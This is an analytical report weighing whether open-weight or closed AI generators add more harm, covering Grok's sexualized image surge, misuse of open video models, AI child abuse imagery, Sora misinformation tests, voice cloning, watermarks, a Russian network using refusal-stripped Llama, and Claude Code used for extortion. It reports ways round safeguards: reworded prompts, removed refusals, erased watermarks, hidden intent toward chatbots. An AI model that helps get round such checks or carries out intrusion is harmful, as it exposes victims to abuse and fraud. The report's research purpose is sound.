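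Conger and colleagues compared the @Grok account's output with MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes until it closed in 2025. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok's 1.8 million images are about 42 times as many, but the two counts are hard to compare. The forum's videos were explicit, took far more work than a single edited picture, and accumulated over years, while @Grok mostly produced images of women in bikinis or underwear and did so in nine days. It would be better to compare the number of people depicted, but nobody has published that figure for Grok. Bouchaud's analysis recognised public figures in only 6% of images, so most of the targets were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

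The comparisons support the conclusion that Grok produced far more public, mildly sexual fakes than any specialist site, but they don't show that it produced more of the explicit kind.

### What caused the surge?

Commentators have blamed the misuse on one-step editing, free access, public replies, Musk's promotion and weak safeguards. Comparing the figures from before and after 31 December can only partly test these explanations.

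The editing button's timing and location count against it as the main trigger of the surge. It was live for all but the first day or two of the nine-day baseline, when the @Grok account posted only 311,762 images. The button also led to Grok's website, whereas the measured surge was in images posted by the @Grok account, which people had been able to ask for edits since April. The Privacy Commissioner treats the episode as proof that the button was dangerous. It may well have been, but its effects would mostly have appeared on Grok's website, where nobody was counting images.

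Free use and public replies were also in place before the surge, so they can't explain its timing. Musk's post can, but the rise may have begun before it. CCDH's count starts two days earlier than the New York Times count and is about 200,000 images larger. If the two organisations counted the same way, more than half of the baseline's images came in its last two days. AI Forensics also says requests to undress people escalated throughout December. Musk may have been joining a craze already under way, though a post from the network's owner would still have spread it much further.

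The role of safeguards is less clear. According to Indicator, CNN reported that the surge followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration with the restrictions on Grok's image generation. There is no evidence that xAI then relaxed those restrictions. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words, but AI Forensics found that plain requests worked.

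The older features still mattered. Musk's promotion would have achieved much less if people had needed to install something or pay. Each public reply also showed readers what Grok would do and how to ask for it, so the replies probably recruited new users. Features that were there all along can determine how large a surge becomes without determining when it starts, and a before-and-after comparison can't measure that effect.

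Grok's rivals ChatGPT and Gemini are also easy to use, but they refused Reuters' requests. Neither produced a similar flood of images, although Indicator notes that people have used both to make some non-consensual sexualized ones. The comparison gives some idea of how much safeguards mattered, but it can't separate their effect from that of keeping the output private, since neither chatbot posts its pictures under a stranger's photograph.

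The effects of the 8 January changes are also hard to separate, because the paywall and the new block on sexualized requests began together. But a paywall should reduce the number of images of every kind, while a filter should reduce the proportion that are sexual. That proportion fell from about half in late December to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Some of the fall may have come before 8 January, but the filter is the likelier cause of the rest, because the paywall could explain it only if subscribers wanted very different images from everyone else. Users may also have lost interest, since Indicator had predicted that the bikini requests would probably die down on their own.

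How much harm Grok added also depends on what its users would have done without it. Open image models and undressing apps were available throughout and did not change on 31 December, so many of the people who joined in that week were probably acting on an idea they had just seen on X. Few of them are likely to have installed a model when Grok's account stopped fulfilling their requests. Others were more committed. Indicator describes Telegram users who traded tips for making sexual fakes with Grok, one of whom complained that the crowd on X would spoil it for the private groups. Such users had other tools available, but no one has tracked how many people in either group turned to them after January.

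## Are open-weight models still the main source of sexual deepfakes?

Before the surge on X, most of the evidence about sexual deepfakes pointed to open models. The pattern dates from 2022. That April, OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, a closed image generator that could make near-photorealistic pictures. OpenAI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data and screened both requests and outputs. In August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that anyone who downloaded the model could remove. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make sexual fakes of particular individuals on a large scale. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion soon became the main tools for making them.

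### Which video generators people use

Kamachee and colleagues then asked whether video generators were following the same pattern. They took ten families of open video models, each downloaded from Hugging Face more than 10,000 times in a month. They searched for each model's name in three Reddit communities devoted to explicit AI content and three general ones. They also searched Civitai, a site where people share modified models and the pictures and videos they make, and an archive of Civitai's models.

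The study divided each model's share of the explicit results by its share of the clean ones. A ratio above 1 means people use the model disproportionately for explicit content. Wan, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40% of the explicit results on Reddit and 16% of the clean ones, a ratio of about 2.5. Four of the ten models exceeded 1 on at least one measure.

| Model | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
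|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the explicit results on Reddit, so a few models seem to dominate. But only Wan's ratio exceeded 1 on all three measures, and LTX-Video's ranged from 0.04 to 2.33, which suggests that the ratios are unreliable for less popular models. Wan accounted for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai but also 91% of the clean ones, so its large share of explicit videos probably reflects its overall popularity there.

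Search results are only a rough guide to abuse. A search for "Cosmos", one of the ten models, could easily return pictures of outer space, and an explicit video may show an invented person or someone who consented. Kamachee and colleagues assumed that models popular for explicit content in general are also popular for non-consensual content, because searching for the latter would have been unethical and possibly illegal. They looked at more than 50 sites and online groups but could not count results on most of them.

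All ten models were open, which is the most serious limit on using the ranking to compare open with closed models. The ranking shows which open models people prefer for explicit video, and it would look the same if closed products produced ten times as much of it.

The researchers compared the open models with one closed model, xAI's Grok Imagine, which they chose because xAI had deliberately allowed it to make explicit videos. In November 2025, they found 0.58 explicit Reddit results for every clean one for Grok Imagine, compared with 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. They concluded that people's use of Grok Imagine was less skewed toward explicit content than their use of the leading open models.

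That is true of those two models but not of the other eight. The three figures appear to be plain ratios of explicit to clean results, because the table's ratios for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are both 1.83 times as large. Multiplying Grok Imagine's figure by 1.83 gives about 1.06, which would put it third out of eleven. Grok Imagine also accounted for 12.7% of the explicit discussion, roughly twice HunyuanVideo's share. So even before the surge, it was one of the video generators that people on Reddit most associated with explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues later added a note saying the surge showed that closed models can also face severe misuse when their safety controls are inadequate.

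### Filtering the training data

People misuse some open models far more than others, which may be partly because of the data developers train them on. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on a huge collection of internet images that included pornography and some child sexual abuse images. It filtered out adult content for version 2, released in November 2022. After users complained, it appears to have gone back to explicit training data for Stable Diffusion XL in July 2023, though it did not publish the details. Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations on Civitai.

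| Version | Explicit search results | Modified models tagged explicit | Explicit models per clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| XL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 1 had 199 times as many explicit modified models as version 2, but most of that difference came from people using version 2 very little for anything, rather than from filtering. The last column implies that version 2 had only about 930 clean modified models, while version 1 had about 75,700, or 81 times as many.

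Filtering may have made version 2 unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not produce explicit images. Others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model's design may have contributed. The comparison also can't show that filtering reduced the total amount of abuse, since anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1. Filtering would reduce abuse more in the first capable model of its kind, because people would have no unfiltered one to return to.

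A developer's statement that it filtered the data doesn't guarantee much either. Alibaba's technical report for Wan has one sentence on filtering explicit material, yet Wan leads the explicit results. None of the ten developers' reports mentioned a staged release or safeguards added after training. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers for details, and only one replied.

### Downloadable models of real people

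Other researchers counted the modified models that reproduce a particular person's likeness. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. (Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image models, during the research.)

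The researchers then labelled 15,349 modified versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, an open image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,083 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. The number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped the month Flux came out. By December, 44% of the small add-on models for Flux on Civitai were for deepfakes. The timing suggests that a better open model can add to abuse even when older ones are available.

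The number of these models that people used to make sexual images is uncertain. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and fewer than 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. Some still hinted at sexual uses in their descriptions, and 14 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted pornographic performers.

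Download counts also don't measure how many images people made, since someone may download a model and never use it, or make thousands of pictures with it. If 14.5% of the downloads led to one sexual image each, they would have produced about 2.2 million, close to the lower estimate for nine days of Grok's public account. At ten images each, the total would be about 22 million. Hawkins and colleagues also missed models that people kept or shared privately. Since their study, Civitai has banned models of real people, though users have re-uploaded many elsewhere.

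### Sexual abuse imagery of children

The evidence against open weights is stronger for the most serious material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, runs one of the few hotlines worldwide with authority to search for sexual abuse imagery of children. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025. They put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law, which includes rape and sexual torture, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

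Analysts found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 the year before, but the total number of images and videos rose by only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of still images must therefore have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,600. It has since risen again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These counts include only what analysts found and could identify as AI-generated, so the true numbers are higher.

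IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them privately with no moderation. IWF doesn't break down the 8,029 items by model, so this is the judgement of analysts who watch offenders' forums. There is good evidence for it, though. In December 2025 one dark web forum offered 202 modified models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims. Offenders could make and share these models because they had the underlying models' weights. Victims whose abuse ended years ago now appear in new images, some of which are worse than the originals.

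Analysts also saw offenders warn one another against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, and some forums ban users who try them. The offenders fear that a company will keep records and police will trace them. An open model on a hosting company's servers would pose the same risk. Open weights matter to these offenders because they can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else keeps a log.

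This evidence comes from forums where secrecy is the norm. An offender who cared little about being traced might use a mainstream product and never join such a forum, so IWF's analysts would be less likely to see him. Some forum users do use mainstream products despite the risk of being traced. On 8 January 2026 IWF said it had found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). In what seems to be the same case, IWF's March report describes a forum user who shared 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok Imagine. Three were criminal, all in the least severe category, and analysts considered another eight exploitative. The analysts could not verify the user's claim.

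Closed products can also help offenders without producing an image. IWF analysts found forum users who had hidden their purpose from closed chatbots and got help setting up open image tools. In those cases the harm depended on both kinds of model. The difficulty of running open-weight models would otherwise have stopped any offender who needed the chatbot's help, at least for a while.

### Undressing apps

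Undressing apps are a large part of the problem, but they are hard to classify as either closed products or open-weight models because they are finished products that often run on open weights. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research company Graphika, which counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023. That figure is old, and some visitors may not have made anything, but it suggests a far larger audience than that of the forums where people exchange models.

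Undressing apps are older than today's image generators. DeepNude, from 2019, had more than 95,000 active users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. It could not produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women. From 2022, open models gave app makers much more realistic and flexible technology that they didn't have to develop themselves.

Whether to attribute an app's harm to the model weights or the product is partly a legal question, and the law is unsettled. According to *Whack-a-Mole*, several American states prohibit creating sexual deepfakes without clearly defining who in the chain is the creator. Kamachee and colleagues explain that a 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue either a provider or a developer of image generators that lacked reasonable safeguards.

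When measuring harm, a deepfake made with an app that runs on an open model counts in full against both the app and the model. As an invented example, suppose pupils in one city make 1,000 fake nudes a year with such an app. If the app disappeared and no other replaced it, a few pupils would run the model themselves and make 50. If the model's weights had never been released, the app's owner would have used older technology, and pupils would have made 200 because the results were less convincing. The app therefore adds 950 fakes and the weights add 800. These sum to 1,750, more than the 1,000 fakes made, because most of the fakes needed both the app and the weights.

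A comparison of open and closed models, however, has to classify an undressing app as one or the other. An app built on downloadable weights counts towards H(open). An app built on a closed model's API would count towards H(closed), but the model's developer could cut off its access. Undressing apps are as simple to use as a closed product, so they support the argument that ease of use drives misuse, but they weaken the claim that closed products are the greater danger.

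The harm from the apps is clearer evidence against open-weight models as a group than against any one model, because if one developer had kept its weights private, an app's owner could have used another open model. Kamachee and colleagues warn developers against using this as an excuse. They argue that the first widely available models shape what users expect and what other people build, and that making abuse harder reduces it even when determined people can get around the obstacles.

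### Committed and casual abusers

Much of the conflict in the evidence disappears once we separate committed offenders from casual users. The committed offenders on the forums IWF studied want secrecy and control, and they will learn difficult software to get them. They would lose little if Grok vanished, but if open-weight models had never existed, they would have had to choose between older tools and companies that might report them. For this group, H(open) is almost certainly greater than H(closed), and the difference is largest for the most severe material.

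Casual users, many of them teenagers, use whatever tools are easiest to find. According to the IWF, people in South Korea circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes through Telegram groups in 2024, affecting more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In a British survey, 12% of people aged 13 to 17 had seen peers use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of someone. A study in 11 countries by UNICEF and partner organisations estimated that at least 1.2 million children had been the subject of sexual deepfakes in the previous year.

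These figures don't show which tools people used. But the South Korean cases came before Grok's public account could edit photographs, so casual abuse was already widespread without it. Children's reports have also increased. Britain's Report Remove service, which helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and some by extortionists rather than classmates.

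If casual users give up easily, small obstacles should matter a lot. Kamachee and colleagues compare these users with people who pirate films and music. One review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find it. The comparison is imperfect because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful alternative, and may either give up or look for another app.

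Comparisons by volume leave out severity. Grok's public account probably posted thousands or tens of thousands of sexualized pictures of children in eleven days, so it may well have exceeded the 8,029 AI items that IWF found in all of 2025. But IWF counts only material that is criminal under UK law, and most of the videos among those items were in the most severe category, while most of the Grok pictures were probably much milder. The worst material still came mainly from people running open models.

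However, legal categories don't measure everything a victim suffers. A girl who was 14 when classmates made fake nudes of her with an undressing app said she felt the same shame and guilt as if the photograph had been real. A mild picture that everyone at school sees may hurt its subject more than an extreme one that stays on a stranger's computer without her knowledge. Offenders who share new images of known victims cause both kinds of harm, since many survivors live in fear that someone who has seen the images will recognise them.

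Among casual users, whether closed products or open weights add more harm depends mainly on the mainstream products' safeguards. When those products block requests for sexual fakes, as ChatGPT and Gemini mostly did in Reuters' tests, people who want them are left with the undressing apps, and open weights are the larger source. But if a product with a large audience allows them, as Grok did in early January 2026, it can add more images than the apps do, though mostly milder ones, because it also reaches people who would never have looked for an undressing app.

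## Do commercial generators give deceivers more than open ones through realism?

Realism matters more to deceivers than to people who make sexual fakes, because fake news footage, a cloned voice or a forged document works only if somebody believes it, while a sexual fake can humiliate its subject even if everyone knows it is fake. If closed generators are more realistic than open ones, each deceptive fake they produce should do more harm. But deceivers may also choose a closed product because it is easier to use or because they have heard of it. Matching closed generators in realism would not make an open model easier to use or better known.

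### Fake news footage

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a closed model that turns a written description into a short video, through a free iPhone app. Two weeks later, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested whether Sora would illustrate false news stories. They work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, and took 20 recent claims from its database, leaving out those about named officials because OpenAI had said Sora would not depict public figures. When Sora rejected a request, they reworded it up to twice.

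Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most looked like television news reports. One video, of American immigration officers detaining a toddler, was more realistic than the blurry picture that had accompanied the original claim. With only 20 claims, the true success rate could be from about 56% to 94%, but even 56% is high for a product whose rules prohibit misleading people through impersonation or fraud.

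In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested Google's closed image generator, Nano Banana Pro, in December 2025 with 30 false claims covering health, politics, the Middle East, well-known brands and Russian influence operations. The generator produced a convincing image for every claim on the first attempt, including nine that involved public figures. Google had no stated policy against depicting public figures.

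Both products can make convincing fakes and seldom refuse, but neither test included an open-weight model, so the results don't show that a deceiver gains anything by choosing these products over an open generator. An open model might well have refused just as rarely. To measure uplift, NewsGuard would have had to illustrate the same claims with an open model such as Alibaba's Wan, show both sets to ordinary viewers, and count how many believed each.

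The evidence on video quality is thin. Sora lagged behind competing video generators by March 2026, according to industry sources cited in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), but that doesn't show how far open models trail the best closed ones. Wan's popularity for explicit videos is weak evidence that its output would pass as news, since people who watch a sexual fake don't need to believe it is real.

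### Which tools made the fakes people saw?

People made some of the most widely seen fakes with closed products. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos that purported to show police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters. The videos drew millions of views in total on X, Instagram and TikTok. Indicator reported at least seven viral Sora videos that falsely showed fighting on an important front in Ukraine. Misbar (2025), a fact-checking site, traced a fake video of an Iranian missile strike near Tel Aviv to Google's video generator Veo 3.

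These cases can't show what share of fakes come from closed products, because investigators often identify a tool by the watermark its maker adds. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom, found apparent Veo watermarks on five videos but could not tell which tool had made most of the others it reviewed. A fake from an open model would usually be among the unidentified ones, as would fakes from closed products that had lost their watermarks.

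Researchers are trying to use statistical traces in a picture, rather than a watermark, to identify the generator that made it. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported better results than earlier methods, but its system's first guess was right only 20.5% of the time on a standard set of videos. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) explains that images usually spread through social networks, where compression and other processing can blur these traces.

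The broader counts don't show which tools were used. EDMO (2026), a European network that monitors disinformation, found that 252 of 1,605 fact-checking articles in December 2025 dealt with AI-generated or AI-altered content, a record 16%. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers a sample of posts from four EU countries in October 2025. Fact-checkers found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. They hadn't measured this before, so the figures can't show whether Sora's launch the previous month made a difference.

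### The Sora app, from launch to shutdown

OpenAI introduced the first Sora model in early 2024. The app that followed in September 2025 let people insert themselves into short videos, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It had 100,000 downloads on its first day, even though users needed an invitation, and a million within five days.

People soon used Sora to show dead celebrities, among them Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers, doing outlandish things. OpenAI cracked down only after the families' estates and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Interest faded quickly, and by January 2026 Sora was no longer among the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*.

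On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, one day after publishing a post about strengthening the app's safeguards. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the API's closing date, so developers could keep building Sora into their own products for another five months.

OpenAI said it shut down Sora to focus and because demand for computing power was growing. A spokesperson told Field that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed to concentrate its computing power on "automated researchers and companies", according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*.

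Journalists added other explanations. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Sora cost about a million dollars a day while its users fell from about a million to 500,000. It also cited copyright trouble, fears that low-quality videos would damage OpenAI's brand, and competition from Anthropic. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* drew on the same report but argued that OpenAI wanted the computing power for its coding and business products, and that neither the bills nor the legal risks were the deciding factor. Boing Boing concluded that Sora would never have made a profit.

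Neither OpenAI nor these reports gave deceptive videos as the main reason for closing Sora. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group Witness, complained to Field that companies seem to change course for business reasons and not because of real harm. The closure probably prevented fewer fakes than Sora had been producing, because people could switch to another company's video generator.

### Cloned voices

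A voice-cloning system imitates a person from a short recording. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting in the state's presidential primary. The Federal Communications Commission later proposed a $6 million fine for the political consultant responsible. The case shows that a cloned voice was already good enough for a phone call, but it is too old to help compare today's open and closed systems.

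Closed voice products were easy to misuse in 2025, when Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Four of the six did not take basic steps to stop people cloning a voice without permission. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to tick a box confirming that they had the speaker's consent, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI required a live recording, but Consumer Reports easily got around that. Descript had the most effective check, which required a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement.

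Researchers have tested whether closed voices are also more convincing, which is easier to do than with video. For *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) recruited 135 American listeners, played them one clip at a time, and asked whether a person or a machine was speaking. They compared ElevenLabs and PlayHT with five open models on natural conversational speech.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested far more systems. In their online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about clips from 138 systems and from real speakers. Müller also works at Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning. The study grouped systems by technical design, so it has no category for open models. The closest is a family of designs that the researchers say dominates open-source work.

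*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, October 2026) tested Qwen3-TTS, a newer open model, against three older open models. Listeners heard a real recording and a clone of it side by side and had to pick the real one, so a perfect clone would fool them half the time.

| Study | How often closed voices passed as real | How often open voices passed as real |
|---|---|---|
| Varadhan and colleagues | 70–71% | 31–50% |
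| Müller and Choong | 39% | 34%, for the family that dominates open-source work |
| Baroudi and colleagues | Not tested | 27–36% for Qwen3-TTS; 1–9% for the older models |

The test by Varadhan and colleagues is the clearest evidence that a closed product gave deceivers more realism. Listeners found the closed voices as convincing as real people, whom they judged to be human 71% of the time. The best open model scored 50%, and further training on good recordings raised that only to 52%.

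The advantage looks much smaller in Müller and Choong's results, at about five points. This may be partly because their game played the most deceptive systems more often, which gave the strongest open models more weight. Listeners were also warier, and recognised real speech as real only 64% of the time.

Open voices have improved since the 2025 test. F5-TTS, the open model that did best on conversational speech in that test, fooled Baroudi and colleagues' listeners only 1% of the time, far less often than Qwen3-TTS did. Their study had only three listeners, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Closed voices may have improved too, but the study didn't include any. Most likely, closed voices still had an edge in late 2026, but a smaller one than in 2025.

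None of these tests reproduces a scam call. The listeners knew that some clips were fake, and they were judging strangers' voices. A mother who gets a call from someone claiming to be her son knows his voice well, but she hears the caller over a poor line and may be frightened. She might notice that a realistic voice isn't his, or believe a bad clone because of what the caller says.

If a mediocre voice clone is often good enough, ease of use matters more than realism. Qwen3-TTS has only 1.7 billion weights, so it fits on an ordinary computer, but a scammer still has to install it. Someone using a hosted product may only need to create an account and tick a box. As with sexual fakes, having to install a model is a bigger obstacle for casual users than for committed ones.

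Voices from open models may also be harder for software to detect. Müller and Choong's detector recognised 84% of fakes from the family that dominates open-source work, and over 90% of those from closed products. An older free detector did much worse on Qwen3-TTS. On recordings of meetings, it flagged at most 13% of the clones as fake, but also 17% of the genuine speech.

### Forged documents

Chomnalez and Rubinson used Nano Banana Pro to make images that included a Russian passport for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and several screenshots of news broadcasts that never happened. They also asked for a post in which the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel insulted some of her customers. The image showed her name, which they had not given, and an invented account name. The analysts thought the product had searched the web for her name.

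That help goes beyond picture quality because it saves a forger from having to look up the details. Someone could get similar help by connecting an open image generator to a search tool, but Google had already done that work for its users. This makes the closed product easier to use for forgery, whether or not its pictures are better. NewsGuard did not compare the product with other generators or show the forgeries to professional document checkers.

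How good a forgery must be depends on who will examine it. A picture of a passport may convince someone scrolling through social media and still fail a bank's identity check. Some influential forgeries are simple. In April 2025 a fake French news site published a forged WhatsApp group chat in which members of the French judiciary appeared to discuss arresting right-wing politicians, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Anyone with a photo editor can fake a chat like that. A better generator would save the forger a little time but would hardly make the result more believable.

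### A propaganda network with its own models

The fake news site belonged to CopyCop, a Russian influence network that chose open models over closed products. Recorded Future, a security company, counted more than 300 websites the network set up in 2025, most posing as local news outlets. It believes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence. The network copies articles from real news organisations and uses a language model to rewrite them with a pro-Russian slant.

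Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop very likely uses its own servers to run versions of Meta's Llama 3 modified to remove refusals. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Dougan spoke publicly about using an "uncensored" Llama model, and in a television interview his screen showed a program that runs models locally. He complained that Western models were biased against Russia's view. Running its own models also meant CopyCop didn't depend on a Western company that could ban it.

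This independence lowered the quality of the network's articles. Some included stray model output, such as notes about rewriting a passage or requests for clearer instructions. Recorded Future thinks that removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions, which would explain some of these mistakes. The model's small size may also have contributed, since the likely candidates have only eight billion weights. A stronger closed model would probably have written cleaner articles if its provider had allowed the work.

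Clumsy text was a nuisance for CopyCop but did not stop it from reaching large audiences. Recorded Future reports that the network's stories regularly got high engagement from real users and sometimes entered mainstream politics. Most of the AI-written articles were padding that made the sites look like real newspapers. The stories that spread relied on fake whistleblowers, forged evidence and friendly influencers.

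Operations like this one need realism more for video than for text. Five of the 20 claims that NewsGuard gave Sora came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five. Such operations could therefore have got similar videos from the app, but the test doesn't show that any of them did. CopyCop also published deepfake videos, including one in which a supposed teenager accused Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse, but Recorded Future did not identify the tools used to make them.

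### How provenance marks offset realism

Companies that run closed generators can mark everything their products make. Every Sora video had a moving logo, and its file included Content Credentials, a record that Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* compares to a digital passport. Google embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark, in the image, video or sound itself. By May 2026, Google had used it to mark more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images that month.

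Visible marks are easy to remove. Rubinson and Chomnalez erased Sora's logo in about four minutes with a free online tool, which left only slight blurring. Many viewers also ignore a logo or don't know what it means. The three viral videos of protesters still had their logos, yet many people appeared to believe them.

Chatbots also relied heavily on the logo. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed three chatbots 20 Sora videos in January 2026, with and without the logo, and asked two questions about each. Without the logo, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With it, Grok failed in 30%, ChatGPT in 7.5% and Gemini in none. The test included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have got a perfect score.

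SynthID is harder to lose, because it survives screenshots, resizing and compression. In a smaller NewsGuard test, Gemini recognised all five Nano Banana Pro images even after the analysts removed the visible mark. In July 2026 SynthID exposed a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell after people copied it between platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

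Checking a suspicious picture has also become easier. In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can upload an image or video to check whether AI made it. The site recognises only content from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Most other companies offer less. When Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies in August 2026, it found six and fooled five of them.

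The checks are also sometimes wrong. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. In January Gemini gave The Intercept contradictory answers about whether a doctored White House photograph carried Google's watermark. Novak used Gemini to generate a picture of two politicians with a McDonald's mascot, and Gemini later labelled only the mascot as fake.

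The voice tests give a rough idea of how often marks would have to expose closed fakes to cancel out their greater realism. Suppose each fake voice either fools its listener or doesn't, and a mark that someone checks in time prevents all the harm. Varadhan and colleagues found that closed voices passed as human about 71% of the time and the best open voice 50%, so marks would have to expose about 29% of the closed fakes to make the two equally useful to a deceiver. With Müller and Choong's smaller gap, exposing 12% would be enough.

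Marks probably don't reach even the lower figure in live phone calls, where the listener has no time to check. They could reach it more easily for pictures and videos on social media, if the platforms checked for marks and told users the results. In Science Feedback's sample from October 2025, only 16.5% of the misleading AI-generated posts had any visible label.

A closed provider also has an advantage in tracing fakes. OpenAI said its internal search tools could match a video to Sora with high accuracy, which could help it find and ban the account responsible. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a provider's records can tie a fake to a specific service, while traces in the picture may identify only a family of models. Even good records don't prove who published the fake, since one person may generate a video and another post it.

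These systems largely fail to cover open models, because people who run a model themselves can leave out any watermarking code the developer released with it. As more people learn to check for marks, they may start to treat an unmarked picture as genuine, which would make a fake from an open model more believable than its quality alone would.

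## Do hosted assistants help cybercriminals more than downloadable models?

Phishing tricks people into giving up passwords or money, so, like fake news footage, it works only if they believe it. But breaking into computers takes working code and hours of effort, so a hacker gains more from AI that does this work than from AI that makes a convincing picture. Since 2025, AI companies have sold coding agents, which write programs, run them and correct their own errors with little supervision, and attackers soon began using them.

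### Attackers who used closed products

One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health services, emergency services and government bodies. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, Claude Code helped find and break into vulnerable networks, sorted the stolen files, and used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one person had done what would once have taken a team. It banned the accounts, built a detector for similar activity and gave technical details to partners, but the criminal had already taken the data.

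Other people in the same report had much less skill. A seller based in Britain offered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or fixed the ransomware's core parts without Claude, and it banned the account and warned partners. North Korean workers used Claude to win and keep remote programming jobs at American companies, and their wages went to the regime. Some apparently could not write basic code or professional English without Claude. Anthropic banned them too, and improved its tools for linking accounts that showed signs of the scheme.

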